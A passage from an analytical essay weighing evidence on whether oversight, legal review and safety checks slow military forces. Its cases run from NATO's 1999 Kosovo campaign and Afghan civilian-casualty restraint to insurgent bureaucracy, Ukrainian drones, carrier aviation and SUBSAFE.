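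GAO reports that some senior officials thought the war lasted two to three times longer than it needed to. They mainly blamed the decision to start gently and escalate, which gave Yugoslav forces time to adapt, rather than the approval process. The allies had expected the bombing to last two days and had approved only about 50 targets in advance. They had also ruled out a ground invasion, so Yugoslav troops had no need to gather where aircraft could find them.

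The estimate also assumes that a quicker war was possible. Some senior US officials doubted that the campaign would have started if every ally had known it would last nearly three months. NATO stayed united, lost nobody in combat and achieved its aims. An article for the Hoover Institution similarly treats the generals' complaints as evidence of how hard it is to fight in a coalition, not as proof of civilian micromanagement. The slow approvals resulted at least partly from the United States fighting alongside allies.

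Short could approve attacks on tanks and other mobile targets without asking governments, but pilots still had to wait for clearance. In *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, Benjamin Lambeth explains that commanders tightened the rules after US aircraft mistook a refugee convoy for a military one and reportedly killed more than 60 people. Unless a target was obviously military, pilots had to get clearance from the air operations centre in Italy. Short often made the decision himself, sometimes after checking live video from a drone. Aircraft circling over Kosovo ran low on fuel while they waited and had to leave to refuel from a tanker.

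That approval was purely military and involved no foreign government, yet it still prevented some strikes. It is impossible to say how many, because other problems also hindered the attacks. Cloud impeded operations on all but 24 of the 78 days, mountains blocked the view of radar aircraft, and Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles in barns and forests. Lambeth still judges that the tighter rules did far more to limit these attacks than the better-known order to stay above 15,000 feet.

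The many layers of approval also failed to catch the campaign's most notorious mistake, the bombing of the Chinese embassy. Short says his pilots hit exactly the building he had told them to hit, which everyone believed was a Serbian logistics headquarters. Adding another reviewer does little good if all the reviewers rely on the same wrong information.

### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how without asking permission. The idea developed in the Prussian army in the nineteenth century, and the US Army and most NATO forces now teach some version of it.

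Suppose a battalion commander orders a company to keep the enemy off a bridge until noon so the rest of the force can withdraw across it. The battalion commander sets the purpose, the deadline, the troops available and the limits, such as a ban on shelling the village on the far bank. The company commander chooses where to put the guns and when to fire. If the enemy appears at a different crossing, the company can move there without asking, because everyone knows the aim is to protect the withdrawal. If the only way to stop the enemy is to shell the village, the company commander has to ask permission or let the enemy through.

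Mission command therefore keeps a good deal of control. It works like pre-authorisation, but the order also gives the reason, which helps subordinates deal with cases the commander did not foresee. They must still account for their actions afterwards.

Delegating authority also takes long preparation. Officers need enough training in tactics and the law to make sound decisions alone, and enough shared doctrine to guess what neighbouring units will do. They practise by repeating orders back in their own words, exercising without a superior's help and discussing their mistakes openly afterwards. Commanders have to learn to leave some bad decisions alone, because subordinates who expect punishment for every error will soon start asking permission again.

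Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that shared understanding makes it safe to delegate. He distinguishes this from seeing the same data, because two staffs with different assumptions, authorities and priorities can draw incompatible conclusions from one screen. AI tools that speed up the analysis can make them diverge faster. He recommends that commanders agree on the problem before anyone asks a system for a course of action. The ELICIT result fits this argument, since players who could freely exchange their theories of the plot gained accuracy without losing time.

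Farnell's main historical example is less secure. He says the coalition broke up Iraq's command network quickly in 1991 because its members shared doctrine and experience. Short remembers that countries joined the coalition on American terms and that any that disliked the plan could stay out. If Short is right, the coalition moved quickly partly because no member had a veto, and better shared understanding might not have made NATO much faster in 1999.

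### Raids in Iraq, 2004–2006

The best-known case for delegation comes from General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US special operations task force that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq. In *Team of Teams* (2015), he writes that the force went from 18 raids a month in 2004 to 300 a month by 2006, with hardly any growth in staff or funding.

McChrystal attributes the rise to two changes he made together. He got units and intelligence agencies that had been guarding their information to share it, mainly through a daily video conference that thousands of people eventually joined. He also let lower ranks make more decisions. Subordinates had been waking him at night to approve strikes, and he noticed that he nearly always accepted their recommendation, so his approval added little but delay. He had expected faster decisions to be somewhat worse, but came to believe they were better.

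McChrystal may have undervalued the requirement for his approval, though. People who know they will have to justify a strike to a general may prepare the case more carefully, and the general's rejection rate does not measure that benefit.

The figures are McChrystal's own, and he had an obvious interest in the result. Over the same two years, the task force also gained more surveillance aircraft and better ways to locate mobile phones, and it got much quicker at exploiting captured documents and computers. Each raid could also produce the names and addresses for the next, so raids might have multiplied even if he had kept approving them. Because he shared intelligence and delegated authority at the same time, nobody can separate the two effects.

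Three hundred raids a month measures tempo, but not how many raids hit the right house or how they affected the war. McChrystal says that a larger share of raids found their target, but violence in Iraq grew worse during 2006. He had replaced some prior approval with closer monitoring, and the daily conference gave headquarters a fuller view of the raiders' work than it had had before. The raiders also remained subject to the law of war and rules of engagement.

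### Armies that guard against their own officers

*The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, gives reasons to doubt that authoritarian armies act faster, an assumption usually behind the claim that oversight loses wars. Many autocrats have more to fear from their own generals than from a foreign enemy, so they promote officers for loyalty, restrict large exercises, stop units from communicating with one another and require approval from the top for even small movements. These practices, which scholars call coup-proofing, make it hard to organise a conspiracy, but also hard to organise an attack involving tanks, infantry and artillery.

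Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran during their war of 1980–1988. Iraq is especially useful because Saddam Hussein changed his methods partway through. Early in the war his officers had little freedom to react without Baghdad's approval, and they fought poorly despite good equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam came to see defeat as the greater danger. He let parts of the army, above all the Republican Guard, train intensively and promote competent officers, and he interfered less in their operations. In April 1988 these units retook Faw in under two days.

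By then Iran was also exhausted and Iraqi forces used chemical weapons on a large scale, so looser control cannot fully explain Iraq's improvement. Talmadge partly addresses this problem by comparing divisions within the South Vietnamese army. Some fought much better than others in the same war under the same government, and she links the difference to how their commanders trained and ran them.

Her work is direct evidence that less constrained rivals can face comparable delays. But not every dictatorship has a slow army. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup, and their army trained hard and gave its commanders room to act. Predicting how fast a particular adversary will be therefore requires knowing whom its rulers fear.

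Coup-proofing also differs from the oversight that reformers in Washington want to cut. It is meant to keep a ruler in power, and it tends to make an army less accurate as well as slower. A legal review that prevents a strike on a hospital may take as long as a dictator's permission to move a tank, but the review benefits the operation itself.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine lets its military units choose many of their own drones, which should give it a lasting lead over Russia if delegation always wins. Units have bought, modified and even built many of their drones since 2022, at first with donations and later with public money as well. A crew whose drones are jammed can call the manufacturer and try a new radio within days. The government has since built this delegation into its procurement. Units earn points for hits that they confirm on video and, since 2025, can spend them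 on models they choose themselves from Brave1, an official online market.

The arrangement helps units adapt quickly, because the people who see a drone fail also decide what to buy next. It works less well at scale, because dozens of brigades with different models need different spare parts and training, small workshops struggle to fill large orders, and a technique one unit discovers may take months to reach another. Units with famous names and good fundraisers can also end up better equipped than others on equally dangerous parts of the front.

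Russia took a more centralised approach. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubicon, a drone organisation that combines combat crews with training, analysis and development. It sends the crews to the sectors the high command considers most important. They targeted supply vehicles and Ukrainian drone operators behind the front, and in early 2025 they helped cut the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. In November 2025 Russia announced that it had formed a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems.

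In Kursk, Russia was also able to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which electronic jamming cannot affect. Central backing helped to spread them, but the best-known early model came from a volunteer group in Novgorod, so Russian invention was no more centralised than Ukraine's. Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, well before Russia created its own, and each side has been copying the parts of the other's organisation that it lacked.

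This makes the war a poor comparison of purely centralised and purely decentralised organisations, and differences in money, manpower and access to Chinese components make it less clear still. It does count against the belief that decentralisation is better for both invention and scale. Units close to the fighting have been good at noticing that a method has stopped working and finding another, while the strength of central organisations has been buying one solution in bulk and teaching it to everybody.

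Ukraine's points scheme is an attempt to combine central control with delegated authority. The government sets the value of each kind of target, and units decide how to fight and what to buy with their points. The government checks the videos afterwards, so no strike has to wait for approval under the scheme. But the scheme can only reward what a camera records, so crews have a reason to prefer a vehicle they can film burning to a less visible target that matters more.

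## Rule-bound states against insurgents and traffickers

Insurgents and drug traffickers fit the usual idea of an ungoverned adversary better than any government does. No lawyer reviews their targets and no parliament can question them. If freedom from the law makes an organisation faster, the effect should be easiest to see in these groups.

### Networks against hierarchies

The best-known theory of their advantage comes from Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2001), in *Networks and Netwars*, a collection of studies that the Pentagon sponsored at the research institute RAND. They used "netwar" for conflicts in which terrorists, gangs or protesters organise as networks, often without a leader. Members contact one another directly and act on what they learn, instead of reporting up a hierarchy and waiting for orders. Small groups can therefore converge on a target quickly and scatter afterwards, which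 Arquilla and Ronfeldt called swarming. They advised governments to form networks too.

The idea spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Government Executive's *Hierarchies And Networks* (2002) reported that some US military and civilian leaders no longer thought nineteenth-century hierarchies could match a network like al-Qaeda. RAND's *It Takes a Network* (2002) criticised the plan for a Department of Homeland Security on the same grounds, calling a hierarchy "a clumsy tool to use against a nimble network".

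This theory mainly concerns how people in an organisation are connected, rather than whether they obey rules. Detectives in different cities can share information without going through their chiefs, but they still need a warrant to search a house. Members of a terrorist group that ignores the law may still have to wait for orders. So even if networks are faster than hierarchies, a state would not necessarily gain the same speed by dropping legal review.

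### Traffickers and the police

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, interviewed former Colombian drug traffickers, some of them in US prisons, about how they organised their work. In *From Pablo to Osama*, Kenney (2006) describes a cocaine trade made up of many independent groups that bought services from one another, and rejects the popular belief that a few "cartels" in Medellín and Cali controlled it. In some networks a core group hired others to transport drugs, sell them and launder the money. In others each group dealt with the next one along the route. Even the largest had no more than three or four layers of management.

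Convicted traffickers may have reasons to play down how organised they were, but Kenney also cites a former US government economist who described the trade similarly. The structure helps explain why arrests had so little effect. Police broke up the main Medellín and Cali groups in the 1990s, and other traffickers took over their routes and contacts. In an earlier article, *When Criminals Out-Smart the State* (1999), Kenney argued that traffickers changed their methods after each setback, remembered what they had learned and kept whatever worked.

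Coca growers also adapted when Colombia relied mainly on spraying their fields from the air between 2000 and 2007. According to a Quincy Institute brief (Schlenker, 2026), spraying greatly reduced the area under coca in the short term but did not significantly reduce cocaine production, because growers changed how they cultivated the crop.

These cases support the belief that outlaws adapt faster than states, but not the usual explanation that oversight slows states down. Kenney blames "competency traps", in which officials keep using the methods they are good at without asking whether they work. Colombia's government needed somebody to notice that spraying was not reducing the supply of cocaine and to change the policy, rather than faster approvals to spray more fields. A good review is supposed to catch that kind of failure and lead to a change in policy.

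Individual drug deals could also be slow. Kenney describes a common routine from the 1980s for delivering cocaine to a wholesaler in the United States. The distribution manager first called Colombia to confirm that the shipment had arrived and to get a list of customers, with beeper numbers and code words. He then sent a customer the number of a pay phone and waited beside it for the call. The two managers met in a busy restaurant, which the distributor's people had scouted beforehand if they could. They stayed there until their subordinates had exchanged a car containing drugs for one containing money, driven to separate houses, counted everything and come back to report.

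A legal wholesaler could have skipped all these steps and sent a lorry with an invoice. Traffickers avoided some checks by breaking the law, but they had to invent their own because the police might be watching and neither side could sue the other for cheating.

Traffickers also had to choose between central control and delegation. "Arturo", who ran a distribution cell in the United States, chose his own customers, storage houses and prices, and flew to Colombia every week or ten days to discuss problems with his boss. Miguel Rodríguez-Orejuela, a leader in Cali, reportedly supervised everything himself, including where to hide cocaine in boxes of frozen vegetables. That required constant telephone calls, which US investigators recorded and prosecutors used in court.

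Splitting an organisation into cells that know little about one another means a captured member can betray only a few people. But Kenney found that a highly divided network had trouble learning from experience, because a cell that discovered a new police method could not easily warn the others.

### When nobody can settle an argument

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones challenged the theory of nimble networks in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008). They define a network as a group of people or organisations who deal with one another repeatedly but have no legitimate authority to settle their disputes. They expect networks to make slow and incoherent decisions because members have to reach agreement or go their separate ways, whereas in a hierarchy the boss can end an argument.

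One of their examples is the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose collection of militant cells. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, which apparently knew little of the plan, kidnapped Quebec's labour minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell promised to free both hostages if the authorities met two of its demands, but the second threatened to kill Laporte unless they met all of them. Laporte died, and the movement lost its popular support.

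The German anarchists of the 1880s show that a network can fail to adapt even when its members understand the problem. Police had infiltrated the movement and kept arresting the couriers who smuggled its banned newspaper into Germany. An anarchist in London proposed giving the job to a small group of trusted people. Rival leaders on the continent objected that a single centre would be easier to attack. Nobody had the authority to decide, so the smuggling continued unchanged and police kept arresting couriers.

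Before 2001, al-Qaeda had a body much like an approval board. Local groups proposed attacks, and a council in Afghanistan picked a few and supplied money and training. Al-Qaeda's leaders closely managed the bombing of two US embassies in 1998 and the attacks of 11 September. After al-Qaeda lost its base in Afghanistan to the US invasion, more groups acted on their own initiative, often with poor results. One man whom al-Qaeda had rejected for a suicide mission planned his own attack on US ships near Gibraltar, and gave away sensitive information after his arrest. Three of the 13 bombs that a local cell planted on trains in Madrid in 2004 did not explode, and evidence from one of them led police to suspects within days.

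The Madrid bombs nevertheless killed about 190 people. The cell did not have to submit its plan to anyone in Afghanistan, and this independence may well have made it both faster and more careless. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones show that removing central review reduced al-Qaeda's reliability, but they do not measure its effect on speed.

They chose prominent and relatively successful networks, reasoning that weaknesses in these would probably exist in others. But they searched those networks for failures without counting how often hierarchies failed in similar ways. They also say they are neither terrorism experts nor criminologists, and they rely on other scholars' histories.

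### The paperwork of secret organisations

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro gives a more general reason why covert groups cannot act as they please. In *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), he argues that their leaders have to both control their members and hide from the government, and that each task makes the other harder. People who are good at violence often want more of it than their leaders think useful. They may also steal, or misjudge the political effect of an attack because they live in hiding. Leaders can send instructions and demand reports, but every message and record might lead the police to them.

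Suppose a leader lets ten cells choose their own targets. Eight carry out their attacks, but three of the eight hit targets that turn the public against the group. If the leader instead sends detailed instructions, police intercept some of the messages and stop six cells, and the remaining four attack the right targets. The leader gives up one useful attack to avoid three harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does, as it does for a commander deciding whether to have a lawyer review strikes.

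In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) studied 90 memoirs by participants in 32 groups since the 1880s to find out how often terrorists accept the risks of keeping records. Fifty-seven memoirs described serious conflicts between what members did and what the group wanted. Sixty-five mentioned at least three levels of authority, and 25 described records that could have helped the authorities catch someone. Former terrorists probably leave much of their paperwork out of their memoirs, so the figure of 25 may be too low.

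Captured files show the same thing in more detail. In October 2007, US-led forces raided a site near Sinjar, close to the Syrian border, and found records of the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. Shapiro and his co-author examined 109 of them, including 44 signed pledges by fighters and 43 reports on staff, equipment and money. Anyone who received money had to sign for it and sign again to show how he had spent it. Local leaders had to send their information on a flash drive every week. A financial report from late 2006 covered nearly two months and grouped spending into broad categories, but by February 2007 one covered 15 days and listed every payment.

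The sample is not random, and the people whose papers the soldiers found may have kept more records than most. Still, the group would probably not have increased its record-keeping under pressure from raids unless its leaders thought it necessary. They told members to avoid keeping information locally because of the danger, but continued to demand that information from them. Shapiro told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the administration the group built between 2006 and 2008 later gave it an initial advantage over other rebels in Syria.

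Nobody recorded how long these checks took, but other evidence shows that control could be slow. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the island of Ambon. Members resisted for several months because they thought the conflict there was political rather than religious (Shapiro, 2008, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*). Osama bin Laden, hiding in Pakistan without a telephone or internet connection, depended on couriers, so an exchange of letters could take weeks or months.

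The Taliban also had written rules. Their code of conduct, the Layha, told fighters to avoid civilian casualties in suicide attacks and reserved some decisions about prisoners for judges and senior leaders. Fighters often ignored it. The United Nations attributed three quarters of the civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2010 to the Taliban and other insurgents. But the code could still slow down the fighters who obeyed it, so the Taliban were not entirely unconstrained.

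Small units could still move quickly. Two men could bury a roadside bomb at night without consulting anyone that day. Iraqi bomb-makers switched to wires and pressure plates after US forces began jamming their radio triggers. Delays mostly affected operations that needed money, training or agreement from several cells. No study has timed comparable decisions on both sides of one of these wars, so it remains unproven which side is faster overall.

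### Restraint in Afghanistan

Insurgent leaders worried about civilian deaths for some of the same reasons their enemies did. In one letter, al-Qaeda in Iraq told a local commander to stop killing people unless they were spies, soldiers or police, warning that otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets."

General McChrystal, who had led the special operations raids in Iraq, was commanding NATO-led forces in Afghanistan by July 2009. He raised a similar concern in a tactical directive that month, warning his troops against "winning tactical victories – but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians. Air strikes and artillery had killed many Afghans in their homes, and an American strike in the village of Granai that May had killed dozens.

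The directive required commanders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to die. They could bomb or shell a residential compound only under specific conditions, which NATO kept secret. Troops could still do so in self-defence if they had no other effective option. McChrystal also wanted Afghan forces to lead any search of a house. Officers called the general approach "courageous restraint".

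Before the directive, a patrol that came under fire from a walled compound would probably have called in an aircraft to bomb it. Afterwards, if the soldiers could withdraw safely, they were supposed to do that or find another way to deal with the gunmen. The gunmen might escape and attack another patrol the next day. Soldiers who complained that the rules lost them fights had a point, since the directive openly accepted that some enemies would get away.

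They also complained that the rules put them in danger, and the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009 became the best-known example. Taliban fighters ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers, who repeatedly asked for artillery and air support. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with them, wrote that officers cited the new rules in refusing to fire artillery, even though the advisers said they were not near the village. Helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans and several Afghans died, one of the Americans weeks later from his wounds.

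Military investigators mainly blamed absent and ineffective leaders at the battalion headquarters. The directive did not forbid fire to rescue troops in such danger. But a rule that requires judgement takes time to interpret, and a nervous officer far from the fighting may refuse a request that the rule allows. Here, the officers interpreting the rule probably caused more delay than its author intended.

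Lower headquarters also added restrictions. In 2010 the journalist Michael Hastings reported in *Rolling Stone* that soldiers in one unit had printed instructions to patrol only where they could be reasonably certain of not having to use lethal force. McChrystal had given no such order. When General David Petraeus replaced him that summer, he kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinates from tightening the rules without his approval. This could remove some delay without weakening the original protection for civilians.

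### Did more soldiers die?

US troop deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to nearly 500 in 2010. The number of American troops there also roughly tripled, to about 100,000, and many of the new arrivals went to Taliban strongholds in Helmand and Kandahar. Deaths per soldier therefore changed much less than total deaths, which critics of the directive sometimes cite as proof that it endangered troops.

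Roadside bombs caused more than half of the deaths. Permission to bomb a house would not usually have saved a soldier once a roadside bomb had exploded, though killing more bomb-makers beforehand might have. Larry Lewis, who reviewed civilian casualties for a US military lessons office in 2013, concluded that forces had reduced harm to civilians without becoming less effective or putting themselves at greater risk. But his review had no comparable group of troops fighting under the old rules, so it cannot show what would have happened without the directive. Average figures may also hide particular battles in which the directive made troops less effective or put them at greater risk.

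According to the United Nations, civilian deaths caused by foreign and Afghan government forces fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, although fighting increased. McChrystal's directive probably contributed, but commanders had begun to restrict air strikes before he arrived, and the 2009 total includes six months before he issued it.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Restraint could also protect troops indirectly, if killing civilians leads to more insurgent attacks. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). Using NATO records of about 4,000 civilian casualties between January 2009 and March 2010, they compared Afghan districts that had similar earlier trends in violence. A typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six more violent incidents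 in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

That is a large effect. If a patrol bombs a compound and kills a family along with two gunmen, the strike may cause half a dozen more attacks in the district. Those attacks might hit a different unit, which helps to explain why soldiers notice the drawbacks of restraint more easily than its benefits. The estimate assumes that the matched districts were alike in every other important respect, but commanders may have used more force where they already expected trouble.

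The same researchers found no comparable long-term effect in Iraq. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro looked for a more immediate effect there. They combined press-based records of civilian deaths with the US military's log of insurgent attacks from 2004 to 2009, and broke both down by district and week. They tested whether changes in civilian deaths in a district predicted changes in attacks there in the next period. They reasoned that once two armed groups are fighting, whether a bystander dies depends partly on chance.

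They found that civilians punished both sides for killing civilians. Insurgent attacks rose when US-led forces killed civilians and fell when insurgents did. The reaction, and so the benefit of restraint, depended on local loyalties. Killings by insurgents did not reduce attacks in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support, and killings by US-led forces did not increase them in religiously mixed areas.

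Condra and Shapiro thought the pattern arose because people who are angry with foreign troops stop telling them where the bombs are, which makes it easier for insurgents to attack. Andrew Shaver and Shapiro later tested this with military records of tips from Iraqis in 2007 and 2008. Tips fell after government or coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. If soldiers have to find the enemy before they can fight, a careless strike may slow their next operation by reducing the number of tips they receive.

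Felter and Shapiro brought these studies together in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), an article about courageous restraint. They argue that protecting civilians was good strategy as well as a moral duty. The article draws on earlier statistical work and the history of the policy in Afghanistan, and does not separately estimate how many attacks the directive prevented. Felter had a personal stake in the question, having led a counterinsurgency advisory team in Afghanistan under McChrystal and Petraeus.

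Afghans judged NATO more harshly than the Taliban for harming them. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in five mainly Pashtun provinces in 2011. Because direct questions about support for the Taliban could have been dangerous to answer, they asked some respondents about a policy on its own and others about the same policy with the Taliban's or NATO's endorsement, and compared the answers. Men who said that foreign forces had harmed them were less supportive of NATO and more supportive of the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for NATO.

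A force that locals regard as foreign may therefore suffer more from each mistake than its enemy does. If so, careful review is more valuable to that force, and the enemy can take less care without suffering as much.

### When indiscriminate force worked

Lyall had reached a very different result in Chechnya. Russian troops there shelled villages at irregular intervals, sometimes while drunk, which made their choice of villages close to random. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he compared shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled. Over the 90 days after the shelling, insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 per cent relative to the others. Villages where the shelling killed more people did not produce more attacks.

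This is good evidence against the idea that killing civilians always creates more insurgents. But 90 days is a short time in a war that lasted for years, and rebels may have moved to other villages. Russia was also willing to use methods that NATO governments would not have accepted in Afghanistan, and it had local allies who could threaten rebels' families. A democracy that copied only the shelling might not get the same result.

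Sri Lanka is a harder case for advocates of restraint, because its government won. In 2009 the army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force, in an offensive that a United Nations panel said may have killed as many as 40,000 civilians. Heavy shelling probably helped the army finish the war quickly. But the government had also gained troops, intercepted the Tigers' arms shipments at sea and benefited from the defection of one of their main commanders, so nobody can say how much its disregard for civilians contributed to the victory.

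Evidence from Vietnam favours restraint. US officials there used a computer program to combine answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score. The program rounded the scores to whole grades, and hamlets with lower grades were more likely to be bombed. In a 2018 article, Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below the rounding thresholds. The two groups were almost identical, except that those just below were bombed more. Bombing increased communist military and political activity and weakened local government.

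Lyall's later study, *Bombing to Lose?*, used US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 operations in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011, including both air strikes and low passes meant to frighten the enemy. Insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days near places that aircraft had bombed, whether or not civilians had died. Lyall thinks insurgents were trying to show local people that the bombing had not weakened them. If he is right, a lawyer who ensured that a strike killed no civilians would not have prevented the extra attacks, though cancelling the strike might have.

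The studies therefore disagree about how restraint works and how large its effect is. They also measure attacks over days or weeks, which is a better guide to a campaign's result than the outcome of a single firefight, but still a limited one. Insurgents may attack less because they are losing, because they already control an area, or because they are waiting for foreign troops to leave.

### The Taliban's victory

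The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021, so restraint did not win the war for the United States and its allies. Any estimate of the benefit of protecting civilians has to be consistent with that outcome. Even if each avoided civilian death prevented several attacks, the reduction in attacks was too small, or had too little effect on the Afghan government's other weaknesses, for the state to be able to defend itself.

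The outcome does not show that restraint caused the defeat. McChrystal issued his directive 12 years before Kabul fell, and later commanders fought under different rules. In 2017 the Trump administration allowed air strikes on Taliban fighters who were not close to US or Afghan troops. American aircraft released more than 7,400 weapons in 2019, more than in any year of the troop surge, yet the Taliban remained strong. Those years are not a fair test of looser rules either, because far fewer foreign soldiers were on the ground by then.

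Other causes contributed much more directly to the collapse. The US government's inspector general for Afghanistan concluded in 2022 that the most important was the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors, which both Trump and Biden supported. Afghan forces depended on US air support and on foreign mechanics to maintain their own aircraft. Corruption had left some soldiers without pay or food, and the Taliban had long sheltered in Pakistan.

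The Taliban's final offensive took nearly all the provincial capitals within ten days, many with little fighting. But Taliban representatives had been arranging surrenders with local officials and soldiers since the previous year, starting in rural villages and working up to districts and provinces.

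## Accidents and output when forces work at high tempo

NATO troops in Afghanistan gave up some strikes to avoid killing civilians. Safety rules can involve a different trade-off, because preventing a crash keeps the aircraft available for later missions. A check that delays every launch by a minute may let a unit fly more over a year, if the check prevents enough accidents and the unit cannot quickly replace its losses.

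### US naval aviation since the 1950s

The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954, more than two a day, and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. The Navy made several changes in the decade after 1954.

One change was the angled deck, which points the landing strip off to one side so that a pilot who misses the arresting wires can accelerate and try again. On the old straight deck, an aircraft that missed the wires ran into a barrier or, worse, into the aircraft parked beyond it. The Navy approved a programme to fit angled decks to older carriers in May 1954, according to a chronology by the Naval History and Heritage Command. The new layout also left room to park or launch aircraft at the bow while others landed, so it made flight operations faster as well as safer.

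Other changes concerned people. A safety centre in Norfolk, Virginia, collected accident reports, and officers began to study accident prevention at the University of Southern California. In 1961 the Navy introduced NATOPS, a programme of standard manuals, checklists and tests for each type of aircraft. Before then, squadrons relied much more on their own habits.

The Navy's most serious accidents, called Class A mishaps, involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a set cost. The figures for 1945, 1953 and 1999–2003 come from Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety*, and those for 1975 and 1997 from Mehuron's *New Flight Safety Record*. Dividing the number of mishaps by the rate gives the approximate hours flown.

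| Year | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Approximate hours flown |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | 15.8 million |
| 1953 | 51.2 | – |
| 1975 | 7.3 | 2.2 million |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.4 million |
| 1999–2003 (average) | 1.89 | – |

It is unclear how much rules contributed to this improvement. The rate had already fallen to roughly 19 by 1961, so NATOPS cannot explain most of the drop. Engines, landing aids and training also improved. Between 1977 and 1992, mishaps with human causes fell more slowly than those with mechanical or environmental causes, which suggests that better equipment accounted for much of the later improvement.

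The table is also weak evidence about output, because total flying fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War as the fleet shrank, not because of checklists. In a four-day exercise in July 1997, the carrier USS Nimitz launched 975 fixed-wing sorties, or about 240 a day. This shows that a force with detailed written procedures can work very fast for a short time. However, the ship had extra pilots and help from land-based tankers, and no second carrier tried the same exercise with fewer rules.

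The Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety* finds the relationship between operating tempo and aviation accidents unclear, although people often blame accidents on a high tempo. Recent annual counts are small enough for chance to affect them a good deal. The Navy had four Class A mishaps in crewed aircraft in fiscal 2013, its safest year on record, and 14 the next year, according to Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015). Rising prices for aircraft parts also push more incidents over the cost threshold used to classify mishaps, as Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* points out. But the Navy's mishap rate in 2025 was its highest in 11 years (Everstine, *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*, 2025), so the long improvement has at least stalled.

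### Who can stop the flight deck

In the 1980s three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea to study how aircraft carriers did so much dangerous work with so few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on two ships under four captains. Their work helped found high-reliability theory, which holds that some organisations can run hazardous operations for years with very few serious failures, and tries to explain how.

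The researchers expected a strict hierarchy, and the ship had one on paper, but during flight operations even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt all flying at once if he saw a danger. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not penalise him for being wrong. Units planned the next day largely by arguing with each other, and senior officers gave direct orders only when the units could not agree.

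Suppose a sailor sees a loose bolt in front of a jet that is about to launch. If he has to tell a petty officer, who tells an officer, who calls the tower, the engine may suck in the bolt before anybody decides. If he can stop the launch himself, the delay is only a minute or two, and only on days when somebody sees a possible hazard. The person nearest the problem can then stop a launch but not order one, whereas mission command also lets subordinates begin actions.

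Before each landing, aircraft carrier crews had to set four arresting-gear engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings and reacted to anything unexpected, but no aircraft had to wait for their approval. On a busy day, crews handled 600 to 1,000 settings, or 150 to 250 landings. Rochlin and colleagues estimated from experienced sailors' memories that an uncorrected error with serious consequences occurred about once in a million settings.

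The crew had to train for a long time to reach this speed. Half the officers left every year and almost the whole crew changed every 40 months, so people were always teaching or learning. After an ordinary refit, a crew spent many weeks practising with a few aircraft at a time before it worked with a full deck. One carrier cut its training by two weeks to save money and had to finish it during a demanding exercise. It managed this, but the researchers thought the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher.

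These observations explain how a check can avoid slowing an operation, but they do not measure how many sorties the same crew would have flown without it. Rochlin and colleagues also noticed that officers in a "can-do" navy hesitate to say they are not ready until matters are serious.

### Submarines after the loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The exact cause remains unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess: a pipe joint burst in the engine room, salt water shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the boat.

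Ultrasound tests during Thresher's last shipyard period had given some warning. Workers tested 145 of about 3,000 brazed joints of the suspect kind, on the understanding that testing must not delay the vessel, and found 14 per cent substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were defective when the boat went to sea.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface in an emergency. Workers must record and sign for their work on each one, and an independent office audits the records. The Navy does not certify a boat without these records, however good the work. Officials review the evidence before sea trials and again before the boat can operate without restrictions.

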